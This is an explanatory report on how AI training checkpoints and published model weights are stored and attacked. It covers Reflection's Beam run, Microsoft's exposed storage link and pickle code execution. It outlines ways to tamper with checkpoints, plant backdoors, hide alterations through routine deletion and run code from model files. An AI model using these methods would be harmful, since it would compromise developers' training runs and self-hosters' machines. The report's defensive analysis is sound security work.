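# Training checkpoints and published models: how each is stored and the security risks of each

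## Training checkpoints, published models and the ways each can be attacked

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. A large language model has billions of these numbers, also called parameters. The weights and a short description of how they fit together are enough to run the model. They are ordinary computer data, so anyone with access can copy, delete or alter them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with a laboratory's know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads, so nobody can take it as a single digital object.

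Developers store a model's weights both during and after training. During training, software saves the state of the run at intervals as checkpoints, so that the run can resume after a failure. When training ends, the developer may release the finished weights, along with the configuration files needed to run them, as a published model. Developers usually publish models on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that stores models and lets the public download them. A self-hoster is a person or organisation that downloads weights and runs them on its own machines.

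A checkpoint is normally kept secret and handled by few people. A published model is no longer secret, but the strangers who use it rely on it being the same file its creator released.

### What the files contain

Training repeats one loop. The model makes predictions on a batch of data, software measures the error and works out how a small change in each weight would affect it (the gradient), and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the weights. Most language-model training uses the optimiser Adam or a close relative. Adam keeps two running statistics for every weight: *m*, an average of recent gradients, and *v*, an average of their squares. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, write the update as

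new weight = old weight − learning rate × *m* / (√*v* + ε)

where the learning rate sets the size of the step and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. These statistics are the optimiser state. Nobody needs them to use the model, but a run that restarts without them can show large spikes or noisy updates, as Sun and colleagues warn.

NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo Automodel*, the manual for a training program from the chip maker, lists a checkpoint file by file. The folder holds:

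- the weights, cut into shards, with one file from each GPU (the processors that do the training);
- the optimiser state, cut up the same way;
- the run's position in the training data;
- the state of the random-number generators;
- the scheduler's state, a settings file and a log of the error so far.

A published model needs less:

- the complete weights, in one file or a few, with an index;
- a configuration file that describes the model's structure;
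- default settings for generating text;
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model takes as input.

In NVIDIA's layout, the publishable files are inside the checkpoint, in a subfolder called "consolidated". NVIDIA recommends creating that subfolder only for the last checkpoint of a run.

### Why a checkpoint is six or seven times larger

Training usually mixes two levels of precision. Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) is fast, but very small values get lost at that precision, so the optimiser works on a separate 32-bit "master" copy of the weights. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 2 bytes per parameter for the 16-bit weights and 12 for the rest: 4 for the master copy and 4 for each of Adam's two statistics. For a model with 7 billion parameters the sums are:

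- published 16-bit weights: 7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 GB;
- checkpoint with master weights and Adam's statistics: 7 billion × 12 bytes = 84 GB;
- the same checkpoint with the 16-bit weights saved as well: 7 billion × 14 bytes = 98 GB.

Software can recreate the 16-bit weights by rounding the master copy, so saving them is a convenience. *LayerCheck* (2026) added a 16-bit copy to every checkpoint so that testing after a restart would be uniform.

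Measured sizes fit the higher figure. Sun and colleagues report 112.47 GB for a checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which is 14 bytes per parameter. MLCommons, an industry body that runs performance benchmarks, gives 105 GB for a model of that size, including 90 GB of optimiser state. The two totals agree if MLCommons counts in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger. Its figure for optimiser state is then equivalent to 12 of the 14 bytes per parameter, so it evidently includes the master copy.

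The rule does not hold for every run. *BitSparse* (2026) assumes that everything is kept in 16 bits, so weights and Adam's statistics take 6 bytes per parameter. With Muon, a newer optimiser that keeps one statistic instead of two, the total is 4 bytes. The 7-billion-parameter model would then need 42 GB with Adam or 28 GB with Muon. NVIDIA, in an article on compressing checkpoints, also arrives at 12 bytes, but counts 2 for weights, 8 for Adam's statistics and 2 for gradients, with no master copy.

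The difference between a checkpoint and a published model matters less to a thief than it may seem. Someone who only wants to run the model needs just the 14 GB of weights. The optimiser state is useful for resuming the training run exactly where it stood, but someone with only the published weights can still train them further by starting the optimiser's statistics from zero.

### From the training cluster to a stranger's computer

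The first copy of the 7-billion-parameter model is in GPU memory and is lost if the machine fails. Failures are common in large training runs. NVIDIA cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. MLCommons calculates that a cluster of about that size should save 155 times a day to limit lost work, which would produce more than 8,000 checkpoints over 54 days.

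The next copy goes to the main memory or disk of the same machine, which engineers call a node. Saving to local disk takes one or two seconds, according to SNIA (2026), a storage industry association. Some copies have to be stored elsewhere, because the copies on a node are lost if it breaks. Han and colleagues' system therefore keeps small, frequent updates in the node's own memory and in the memory of a neighbouring node, and sends full checkpoints less often to remote storage. The remote storage may be a shared file system, which many machines use as if it were a local disk, or object storage such as Amazon S3, which keeps files in named buckets reached over the network. Once the remote copy is safe, the system deletes the older copies in memory.

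Remote copies of checkpoints can last much longer than the training run. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* describes software that saves each checkpoint to the node's disk and uploads it to S3 in the background. The disk copy disappears when the job ends, but the S3 copy stays until someone deletes it. The setting that limits the number of saved checkpoints applies only to the local disk, so an engineer who sets it to two could have hundreds in the bucket without realizing it.

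To publish a model, the developer converts the last checkpoint into the smaller set of files and uploads them. The training code behind *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of openly released models, includes a tool for converting checkpoints to Hugging Face's format. On Hugging Face, the files go into a repository, a folder that holds one model's files and their history. Each recorded version is called a commit and is identified by a fixed code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face held over 2.1 million models at the time of its survey.

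When someone downloads a published model, their program saves it in a cache, a folder of files kept for reuse. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* gives the default location as a hidden folder in the user's home directory. The cache stores each distinct file once and keeps a folder of links for every commit the user has downloaded. Several popular programs for running models, including Transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp, share this layout. The program then loads the weights from the cache into the memory of the user's own GPU. If the creator later withdraws the model, the cached copy remains.

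### Tampering, theft and exposure

Tampering means altering stored weights. Theft means copying them without permission. Exposure means leaving the weights, or the keys to them, accessible to people who should not have them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, uses similar categories. Its "critical safety incidents" include unauthorised access to weights, modifying them and exfiltrating them (copying them out). But the clause covers only incidents that result in death or bodily injury, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, so it does not cover an ordinary leak.

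Theft of a model's weights harms its creator first. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's structure, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. The thief can also use the model without the creator's restrictions or monitoring, which may harm the public if the model is dangerous. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no further value once the model is public.

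That holds only for secrecy. Tampering with a published model hurts self-hosters, who may run altered weights, or malicious code bundled with them, under a name they trust. The alteration may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. Tampering during training hurts the creator, who may lose weeks of work or unknowingly release a damaged model, which would also harm every self-hoster.

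An access token is a secret string that lets a program read or write an account's files. The harm from a leaked token depends on what it allows. A token that can read an unreleased model exposes the model's creator to theft, while one that can write to a popular repository endangers the people who download from it.

### File formats, hashes and signatures

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saved objects. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Loading a pickle file can run code that its author put there. PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that accepts little besides arrays of numbers and simple values.

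A safetensors file holds only numbers and a plain header describing them, so loading it runs no code from the file. Hugging Face designed the format to replace pickle and gave it to the Linux Foundation in March 2026, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* summarises an outside audit that found no critical flaw that led to code execution.

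GGUF stores a model's weights and metadata in a single file. Hugging Face's *GGUF* explains that the format supports quantised weights, which use fewer bits each and let large models run on local machines. At 4 bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model shrinks to roughly 3.5 GB.

A model stored in a format that carries no code can still pose security risks. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code, all in loading features that their makers promoted as security-oriented. Some of those features read formats made of plain data, so security depends as much on the program that reads the file as on the file itself. A checkpoint folder can also mix formats. In NVIDIA's listing, the weights may be in safetensors while the data position, random state and scheduler are in PyTorch's own files, which build on pickle. Safetensors also gives no protection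 against altered weights.

Detecting altered weights requires a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing a single weight changes the hash. But a matching hash shows only that two files are the same, so an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash posted beside it will go undetected. Converting weights to GGUF also changes the hash, so a self-hoster can't check the converted file directly against the creator's original.

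A signature is a cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or identity approved a file. An attacker who replaces both the file and its published hash would still need the signer's key to forge the signature. The signed file may still be harmful. In its list of controls for stored weights, RAND recommends hashes and signatures to protect against supply-chain attacks and manipulation of the model, and encryption with restricted access to protect against theft.

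### Four questions for any stored copy

Anyone who can write to the files can tamper with them. For a checkpoint, only the training job and a few administrators should have write access, but in practice more people or programs may have it. For example, Red Hat's software puts the S3 keys where every process in the training job can read them, so a malicious library inside the job could use them too.

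Who can read the files? Before release, this determines who could steal the model. After release the answer is everyone.

Checkpoints left in a forgotten storage bucket can be stolen for as long as they remain there. A malicious model file that reaches a download cache stays there even after the hub removes its own copy.

Software that loads a checkpoint or published model may not check whether an attacker has changed the file. NVIDIA's training program automatically finds and restores the most recent checkpoint when someone restarts a run. Han and colleagues' system looks for the latest version that can be recovered on every GPU. That check catches an incomplete save, but an attacker's file would pass if it were complete and well-formed. For self-hosters, Hugging Face's cache names files by their hashes, but the lookup steps in its documentation go from version to commit to file without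 recomputing the hash.

| | Training checkpoint | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write | The training job and a few trusted staff | The creator's account, and anyone who holds its write tokens |
| Who can read | The same small group, unless keys leak | Anyone, mostly people unknown to the creator |
| How long copies last | Usually short, but until deletion in object storage | Permanently, since nobody can recall downloads |
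| What software checks on loading | Mainly that the save is complete | Whatever the self-hoster's program and settings require |

Some developers also publish checkpoints from the middle of training, which lets researchers study how an ability develops. *How2Everything* (2026), for example, tested a series of checkpoints from Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model on writing how-to instructions, and the score rose from about 4 at step 14,000 to about 22 at step 1,413,814. For security purposes, each of these checkpoints counts as a published model once it is uploaded.

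## How Reflection's Beam run saved and replaced its checkpoints

Reflection AI, an American company, released the weights of its first open model, Beam, on 16 October 2026, as Marshall reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026). Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company saved those weights during training and how often it had to go back to a saved copy.

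Beam has 501.3 billion parameters. Reflection spent 21.9 days on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, using 6,144 GPUs. The cluster did other work for 1.7 of those days. In the remaining 20.2 days the job stopped 103 times, about once every 4.7 hours, and each time the software restarted the whole job from a checkpoint. The median wait for the first new training step was 9.7 minutes, and the job typically lost about an hour per restart, including the slow return to full speed.

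A full pretraining checkpoint took up 7.7 TB, while the 16-bit weights that Reflection later published take up about 1 TB. The software saved a checkpoint every 250 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, the small units into which the tokenizer cuts text, at about 50 million per step, so the run took roughly 473,000 steps. Each step lasted about 3.1 seconds, so the software saved a new checkpoint about every 13 minutes.

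### Saving while the GPUs keep working

The simplest way to save a checkpoint is to pause training until everything is written to storage. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BITSNAP*, calculate that a fast solid-state drive writing 3.5 GB per second would take about 11 minutes to save a 2.3 TB checkpoint of GPT-3. At that speed, saving a Beam checkpoint would take 37 minutes, nearly three times the interval between saves.

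Reflection used asynchronous saving, which does most of the work in the background:

1. Between two training steps, the software pauses briefly to list what it has to save and starts copying it out of GPU memory.
2. The copies go into reserved areas of the node's main memory. Training resumes while the copying continues.
3. Before the optimiser next changes the weights, it waits for the copying to finish. Otherwise one checkpoint could mix weights from before and after an update.
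4. A separate program on the node writes the copied data to storage.
5. Once every part has reached storage, the checkpoint is complete and the job can restart from it.
6. Older checkpoints can now go, depending on the rule for how many to keep.

Training can continue during the copying because the weights do not change until the optimiser updates them at the end of each step. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpointing system based on the same observation. In tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters with 256 GPUs, training runs with checkpointing finished 1.3 to 2.2 times faster than with earlier asynchronous systems.

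Reflection had a separate program write its checkpoints so that a storage fault could not freeze the training job. The program can also finish writing a checkpoint after the job has crashed. Every node therefore has a second program with access to part of the model, and stopping the training job does not stop that program. An attacker who controlled the program could alter the data between the GPU and storage. The weights on the GPU would still be correct, so the training measurements would look normal until a restart loaded the altered copy.

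The completeness check in step 5 can also hide tampering. Peng and colleagues give an example with four GPUs that save every 20 training steps. One GPU fails to finish saving its part of the checkpoint at step 100. On restart, the software finds that the newest checkpoint available on all four GPUs is from step 80, so it deletes the broken one and resumes from there. This is the right response to a crash, but if an attacker's clumsy edit had made the checkpoint unreadable, the same routine would delete the evidence.

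### Thousands of files in one checkpoint

No GPU in the Beam run held the whole model, so each one could save just its own portion. If the 7.7 TB checkpoint were split evenly, each GPU would save 1.25 GB. A node with four GPUs would then write 5 GB, which would take the drive in Peng and colleagues' example less than two seconds. Shared storage still has to receive all the portions at once, and with a checkpoint every 13 minutes, Beam's had to take in an average of 10 GB per second.

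Sharding also increases the number of files. Maurya and colleagues counted 156 files in a checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on eight GPUs, of which 140 held weights, eight held optimiser state and eight held other data. An attacker needs to alter only one of them, so an integrity check has to cover every file and the list of which files belong together.

To shorten restarts, Reflection had some of the GPUs read the checkpoint and broadcast it to the others. An altered shard would then spread from the GPU that read it to every GPU that needs the same weights. Reflection also saved time by centralising the search for the checkpoint to load, but anyone who could tamper with that search could choose which checkpoint the job resumed from.

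### From memory to distant storage

Copying a checkpoint from the node to remote storage can take minutes. Red Hat's benchmarks include a 21 GB checkpoint, which would take about five minutes to upload to S3 at their top speed of 68 MB per second. If the node fails during the upload, the job has to resume from an older checkpoint.

Where checkpoints are stored also affects who can reach them. Red Hat notes that checkpoints on a cluster's own storage volume are tied to that cluster, while those in S3 are accessible from any cluster and easy to share with collaborators. A thief with the right S3 keys could therefore reach the checkpoints without breaking into the training cluster.

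Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage if they are stolen, but they can interrupt training. In the Beam run, the credentials that identified the job to other systems expired partway through, and the job crashed. Reflection then made the software wait and retry when a request involving these credentials failed.

Meta's recent history shows the industry's move towards object storage. When Meta trained Llama 3, its software used storage through an interface resembling a shared file system. In a July 2026 account of its storage, Meta says that it has been slowly moving training to object storage, as has the rest of the industry. It describes four tiers of storage, from the fastest to the slowest:

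- main memory in the GPU machines;
- flash drives in the same machines;
- flash storage in the same region;
- hard disks in a worldwide system, which hold the authoritative copy.

Meta designed these tiers mainly for training data, but checkpoints use the same storage software. Hundreds of GPUs may request the same weights at once after a restart, so Meta keeps frequently read data in spare memory across its GPU machines, which serves about 80% of reads. Saving checkpoints causes surges of writes, which used to congest the network and eventually stall GPUs. Meta's software now adjusts how many transfers run at once, but Meta still lists saving without stalls "at even higher scale" as future work.

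Because of the memory cache, copies of weights may be on machines that aren't using them. Meta also removed the servers that relayed all data between storage and the GPU machines. Those servers would have been a good place to detect someone copying an entire model. Without them, a security team has to look for bulk copying in the records of file requests or on the storage servers.

### How often to save

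Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work that must be repeated after a failure. *LayerCheck* cites earlier findings that checkpointing can take up to 12% of training time, and 43% in extreme cases. In 1974, John Young published the standard rule for choosing how often to save, and John Daly refined it in 2006.

Suppose that each save holds up training for *C* seconds, that failures come *M* seconds apart on average and that the job saves every *T* seconds. Saving then takes up a fraction *C*/*T* of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so repeated work takes up a fraction *T*/(2*M*). The total is smallest when the two fractions are equal, which gives the Young–Daly interval:

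*T* = √(2 × *C* × *M*)

For Beam, 20.2 days divided by 103 recoveries gives an *M* of about 16,900 seconds, or 4.7 hours. Reflection does not say how long each save delayed training. If the delay were 30 seconds, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 30 × 16,900), or about 1,010 seconds (17 minutes). Saving and repeated work would each take about 3% of the run's time. The formula leaves out restart time because it is the same for each failure, however often the job saves.

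Less reliable clusters need more frequent saves. LayerCheck cites large training runs that fail as often as every 45 minutes. With the same 30-second delay, the interval between saves falls to under seven minutes and the combined loss rises to about 15%.

Reflection reports that its background saving had a negligible effect on training, so the true delay was probably much shorter than 30 seconds. With a one-second delay, the formula gives an interval of about three minutes between saves. But writing 7.7 TB every three minutes would require more than 40 GB per second, so storage speed would limit how often checkpoints could be saved. Google's *Boost Training Goodput* describes software for continuous checkpointing, with settings such as a minimum gap of 30 seconds between saves.

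Reflection saved checkpoints even more often in its later reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, automated checks score the results, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The software saved a full 14.5 TB checkpoint every two steps, so if the training machines failed, Reflection would lose at most two steps of training.

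### Which checkpoints to keep

At 473,000 steps and one checkpoint every 250, the pretraining run would have produced about 1,890 checkpoints. Keeping them all would have taken 14.6 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 TB). Both figures are estimates because Reflection adjusted the interval for the last fifth of the run. Reinforcement learning would have filled storage faster, adding another 7.25 petabytes every 1,000 steps.

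Most developers therefore delete old checkpoints automatically. Trainer, a program in Hugging Face's Transformers library, can do this, for example. According to the *Transformers documentation*, it keeps every checkpoint unless the user sets a limit called `save_total_limit`. If the limit is two, Trainer deletes the first checkpoint when it saves the third. It can also keep only the checkpoint with the best test score. If the user sets a limit of five and asks for the best model at the end, it keeps the best checkpoint and the four newest.

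Another approach is to also keep some older checkpoints at regular intervals. A sample in *ocp.v1.training module*, part of the manual for Google's checkpointing library Orbax, keeps the ten latest checkpoints and one from every 10,000 steps. Orbax deletes nothing by default, so an engineer who wants old checkpoints removed has to set a rule like this.

Reflection's account of its checkpointing does not give a retention rule. The table applies some common rules to Beam's pretraining figures.

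| Rule | Checkpoints at the end of the run | Storage | How far back an engineer could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | About 1,890 | 14.6 PB | Any point in the run, to within 13 minutes |
| Keep the last two | 2 | 15 TB | Less than half an hour |
| Keep the last ten | 10 | 77 TB | About two hours |
| Keep the last ten and one per 10,000 steps | About 57 | 440 TB | Two hours in detail, then one point every 8.6 hours |

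Some systems save space by writing less each time, which complicates deletion. Peng and colleagues save a full base checkpoint and then record only how the weights differ from it. If 15% of the weights have changed, the 16-bit copy of the weights shrinks almost fivefold. But deleting or altering the base file also ruins the checkpoints that depend on it.

LayerCheck, designed for post-training, saves a layer only after it has changed enough. To recover, it combines the latest saved copy of each layer. In tests, it saved most layers about every 200 steps and forced a save after 1,000. An altered layer could therefore remain in the restart point long after other layers had been replaced. Engineers also can't safely delete an old folder just because newer ones exist, since it may hold the latest copy of a layer.

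### What overwriting destroys

Suppose an attacker alters Beam's weights and an engineer notices strange behaviour a day later. If the software kept only the last ten checkpoints, it would have deleted every clean copy about two hours after the alteration. The engineer could not restore a clean checkpoint or compare checkpoints from before and after to see which weights had changed. An insider sabotaging the run could rely on this routine deletion to remove the evidence.

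Saving a milestone every 10,000 steps would leave a clean copy from at most 8.6 hours before the alteration. Going back to it would still be expensive, because Reflection would have to repeat all the training since that copy was saved. But the milestones on either side of the alteration would show roughly when it happened.

Milestones are also worth keeping for ordinary reasons. Maurya and colleagues note that error sometimes jumps suddenly during large runs, and that the most practical remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and change something before continuing. Keeping only the newest checkpoints may leave none from before the problem began.

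Keeping full milestones for the whole of Beam's pretraining would take about 360 TB. Keeping 16-bit copies of the weights would take about 47 TB, which would be enough for investigators to compare weights but not for engineers to resume training exactly. Either choice also leaves additional complete models in storage that a thief could steal, so the archive needs stricter access controls than the folder the training job uses every 13 minutes.

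Some evidence of tampering can remain after a checkpoint is replaced. Reflection logged the overall size of the weights and gradients in each layer and stored these measurements separately from the checkpoints. It set alerts for jumps in error or gradients, and the engineers on call recorded every failure and restart in a shared logbook. A crude alteration would probably show up in these records, but a backdoor that changed few weights and left the model's normal performance intact might not.

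### How an alteration passes into later checkpoints

A running job uses the weights in GPU memory and normally does not read its stored checkpoints, so altering a checkpoint has no effect until a restart loads it. In Beam's pretraining, a newer checkpoint became the restart point within about 13 minutes. If failures occurred at random, every 4.7 hours on average, an attacker who altered one new checkpoint would have about a 1 in 22 chance of the job loading it.

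That offers little protection against an attacker with continuing access, who could alter every new checkpoint, or alter one and then crash the job so that it reloads from it. In a run with 103 recoveries, one more recovery would hardly stand out. If the checkpoint uses pickle, loading it could also run the attacker's code.

After the restart, the altered weights are in GPU memory, and the next checkpoint includes them. Each training step normally changes the weights only slightly. In Peng and colleagues' test of GPT-2 Medium, 15% of the 16-bit values changed between steps 500 and 501. Further training may weaken an alteration, but nothing in the process is designed to restore the original values.

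After pretraining, Reflection trained Beam further on technical material and long documents, in a stage it calls midtraining. The final model started from the checkpoint this stage produced. Reflection then made two smaller, lower-precision versions from the final model's 16-bit weights and published all three. If an alteration made during pretraining had survived these stages, it could have reached self-hosters in all three versions, and each file would still have matched the hash of the file Reflection uploaded.

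To detect changes to a stored checkpoint file, the software can hash the file when writing it and again when a restart loads it, then compare the two hashes. Comparing the hashes of successive checkpoints does not help, because training changes the weights between them. For Beam, each node would have had to hash only about 5 GB, which takes seconds. The list of hashes should be stored where the training job can add to it but not rewrite it.

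This check protects a checkpoint only while it is in storage. If someone alters the weights before the software computes the hash, the altered file will pass. Detecting the change requires other evidence, such as the training measurements or an independent copy from earlier in the run.

### When deleting a checkpoint deletes its backup

A copy of a checkpoint in a second location may not be a backup. According to AWS's *Checkpoints in Amazon SageMaker AI*, a training program on SageMaker, Amazon's service for training models, runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and saves checkpoints to a local folder. SageMaker copies them to S3 during the run and copies existing checkpoints back to the folder when a job starts. Deleting a checkpoint in the container also deletes the S3 copy.

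This keeps the two locations consistent and prevents old files from accumulating. But a program that can delete files in the local folder can also delete the S3 copies, even if it has no S3 keys of its own. A faulty clean-up script would delete them too, and a retention limit of two would leave only two checkpoints in S3. Red Hat's software avoids this problem by leaving the S3 copies alone.

Files can also be lost when one machine overwrites another's. AWS warns that when several machines train one model, they all send checkpoints to a single S3 location, and SageMaker does not add anything to the file names to tell them apart. Engineers have to choose distinct names themselves.

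S3 versioning keeps the earlier version of a file when a program deletes or overwrites it, and S3 can also lock files against deletion for a set period. Versioning helps only if the training job's credentials don't let it delete old versions too. Versioning every checkpoint of a run like Beam's would bring back the problem of storing 14.6 petabytes. It is cheaper to copy selected milestones to an archive in a separate account that the training job cannot access. That account has to do the copying, because a training job with keys to the archive could delete the archive too.

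### Weights outside checkpoint storage

Reflection's reinforcement learning run had up to 1,920 GPUs for training and another 8,576 for inference, which here means running the model to attempt the tasks. The inference servers needed new weights after each training update. Writing a checkpoint and reading it back would have been too slow, so the servers fetched the weights directly from the training machines' memory and passed them on to one another. Updating the servers this way took 12 seconds.

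Many copies of the unreleased model were therefore in memory at once. Reflection uses eight GPUs to run the published 16-bit model at its full input length. If the inference servers also used eight GPUs per copy, 8,576 GPUs would have held more than 1,000 copies. The copies were not always identical because servers adopted each update at different times.

The servers verified the weights they received before using them. Comparing the weights with the training machines' copy would catch errors or tampering in transit, but not earlier tampering on the training machines. Reflection also recorded which version of the weights had produced each token. Investigators could use those records to identify training data that came from a bad version, although the servers would have replaced that version long before.

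Strict permissions on checkpoint storage would not stop someone who could read an inference server's memory.

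## Microsoft's open storage link: when write access to stored weights runs code

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft put a download link for some image-recognition models in robust-models-transfer, a public GitHub repository. The link led to Azure Storage, Microsoft's object storage service. Nearly three years later, the cloud security company Wiz found that the link gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 TB of private files. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, anyone with the link could also overwrite or delete files in the account, including the models.

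The private files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 Microsoft employees. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the backups held credentials for Git, Docker and Slack, and keys to Azure storage accounts. Microsoft (2023) says that both employees had left the company, that the link exposed no customer data and that it put no other internal services at risk.

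### How one link opened the whole account

The owner of an Azure storage account can share files by adding a token, called a shared access signature (SAS), to a web address. The token lists what the holder can access, what they can do there and when the permission expires, and it is signed with the account's secret key. When someone opens the link, Azure checks the signature and grants the access the token lists.

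A download page only needs permission to read the model files, but Microsoft's token gave "full control" over the entire storage account. The token was first set to expire on 5 October 2021. The day after that date, someone extended it to 6 October 2051.

Administrators had little chance of noticing the token. The creator signs this kind of token in a web browser, so Azure keeps no record of it, and the account still looks private. To cancel one, the owner has to replace the account key, which also disables every other token signed with it.

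Microsoft's own scanner found the link in the GitHub repository but wrongly marked it as a false positive. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. Both companies published their accounts on 18 September. Microsoft has since extended GitHub's scanning to flag any SAS token that grants excessive permissions or expires too far in the future. Trend Micro, another security company, found tokens with the same fault in the distribution of Microsoft's PC Manager software.

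### What an attacker could have done to the models

Microsoft's account covers the information outsiders could read but does not discuss the write permission, which was the greater danger to people who downloaded the models. The repository's instructions were to download a model file from the link and load it with a script. An attacker could have replaced that file with one that ran malicious code, and the download would still have come from an address Microsoft had published.

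Wiz describes the files as TensorFlow checkpoints in pickle format. The format is probably right, but the files more likely came from PyTorch. PyTorch's files use pickle, while Digregorio and colleagues list checkpoints from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, as raw data. Users of both libraries give files the ending "ckpt", so the ending does not identify the library. The format matters because replacing a file of raw numbers changes the model but does not by itself run code.

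Neither company reports that anyone altered a model. An altered file would have affected only people who downloaded and loaded it, so Wiz overstates the risk when it writes that an attack would have infected every user who trusted Microsoft's repository. The link gave no access to the GitHub page, so if the researchers had listed each file's hash there, a user who checked the hash could have detected a replacement.

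### How loading a pickle file runs code

Numbers and text are easy to save. Python programs also use more complicated objects, such as PyTorch's tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights. Programmers can define new types of object whenever they like, so pickle has no fixed method for rebuilding them all. Instead it writes a list of instructions for rebuilding each object, and Python follows the list when it loads the file:

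1. The first instructions place simple values, such as numbers and pieces of text, on a working pile.
2. Another instruction names a function, and Python fetches it from the libraries on the computer.
3. The next instruction calls that function, using values from the pile as its inputs.
4. The result goes back on the pile, where it can become part of a larger object.
5. When the instructions end, Python hands the finished object to the program that asked for it.

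In a legitimate weights file, the function in step 2 is a PyTorch function that turns stored bytes into a tensor of the right shape. But with ordinary pickle, whoever writes the file can choose any function that Python can find, and the inputs to it. That includes functions that start other programs or send data over the network.

Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* explains that the function runs before the loading program can check what type of object it has received. The file can then build the real weights, so the model works normally and the user has no reason to be suspicious.

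The attacker's code runs with the same permissions as the program that loaded the file. On a self-hoster's computer, it may be able to read personal documents and saved access tokens. On a training machine, it may have access to the weights in memory, the training data and the credentials for other systems. Write access to one storage bucket can therefore give an attacker access to data and systems outside the bucket.

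Python's developers have long warned users to unpickle only data they trust. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) repeats that warning and adds that its authors knew of no machine-learning file format with a built-in checksum, a value used to detect changes. Attackers have since uploaded malicious pickle files to model hubs. They can also change a model's numbers without adding any code, as the makers of the demonstration model PoisonGPT did.

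### Storage as part of the training cluster

A training job that restarts from a pickle checkpoint faces the same risk as the people who downloaded Microsoft's models. Amazon's managed tiered checkpointing service keeps checkpoints in the memory of the training machines and copies them to S3. It uses pickle to load the S3 copies. AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing* therefore warns that the bucket "becomes part of your cluster's trust boundary", meaning that the machines act on data from the bucket without checking where it came from.

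If a company closely guards logins to its training machines but lets several teams write to the same bucket, anyone on those teams could run code on the machines without having an account on them. AWS advises customers to limit bucket access to the training cluster's users and roles, and to log requests so they can spot unusual access.

Huawei similarly warns users of its AI software that unauthorised users must not have write permission for the checkpoint folder or the folders above it. The parent folders matter because someone who can write to one can often rename the checkpoint folder and put another in its place, without changing any file inside the original.

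AWS also tells customers to choose bucket names carefully. Two customers cannot use the same name, so an attacker may be able to register one that someone else's software expects to use. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2026 that this was possible with Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running models. Google's software for uploading models used a predictable bucket name by default and did not check who owned the bucket.

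In Unit 42's test, the victim's upload went to a bucket the researchers controlled. They replaced the model 1.4 seconds after it arrived, about a second before Google's service read it. Their code ran when the victim deployed the model, and obtained credentials that could read other models in the same Google-managed project. The attack required no access to the victim's account. Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google added a random element to the bucket name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April.

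### Pickle files alongside safetensors weights

A checkpoint still contains pickle data after its weights are moved to safetensors. Hugging Face's Trainer saves the state of the random-number generators in a separate file and loads it when a run resumes. NVD's *CVE-2026-1839 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, says that Trainer loaded this file without requesting PyTorch's restricted mode. With PyTorch versions before 2.6, a malicious file could therefore run code. The developers fixed the flaw in a pre-release of Transformers version 5.

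PyTorch's own system for large runs has a similar weak point. It saves at least one file per process (usually one process per GPU), plus an index of which file holds which part of each tensor. In version 2.7, PyTorch loads the tensors in restricted mode but reads the index with ordinary pickle.

According to *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), the manual for PyTorch's checkpoint system, every process reads the index before it loads its own data. One altered index could therefore run code in every process of a job. In a run the size of Beam's pretraining, with one process per GPU, that would be 6,144 processes. NVIDIA's Megatron Core, a library for training very large models, builds its checkpoint format on the same PyTorch system.

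Software loads checkpoints to convert them as well as to restart runs. In April 2025, the security company HiddenLayer (2025) reported a flaw in PyTorch Lightning, a library that handles much of the routine code for training. Lightning includes a tool for checkpoints made with DeepSpeed, a system for training across many GPUs. The tool combines a checkpoint's many files into a single set of weights. It unpickled one of those files, which would run any code in it.

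If the computer that converts a checkpoint for release also holds a token for uploading to a model hub, malicious code in an old checkpoint could reach the published model too.

There is little technical need for pickle here. Optimiser state consists of numbers, so it fits in safetensors. A program could save the position in the training data, the random-number state and most settings as plain numbers and text. Developers use pickle mainly because it can save almost any Python object without extra work.

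### PyTorch's restricted mode and its flaws

PyTorch's restricted `weights_only` mode still reads pickle files but stops with an error if a file names a function or type that is not on an approved list. PyTorch has used this mode by default since version 2.6, according to NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package*. The mode blocks the simplest form of the attack, in which the file names a function that runs the attacker's commands.

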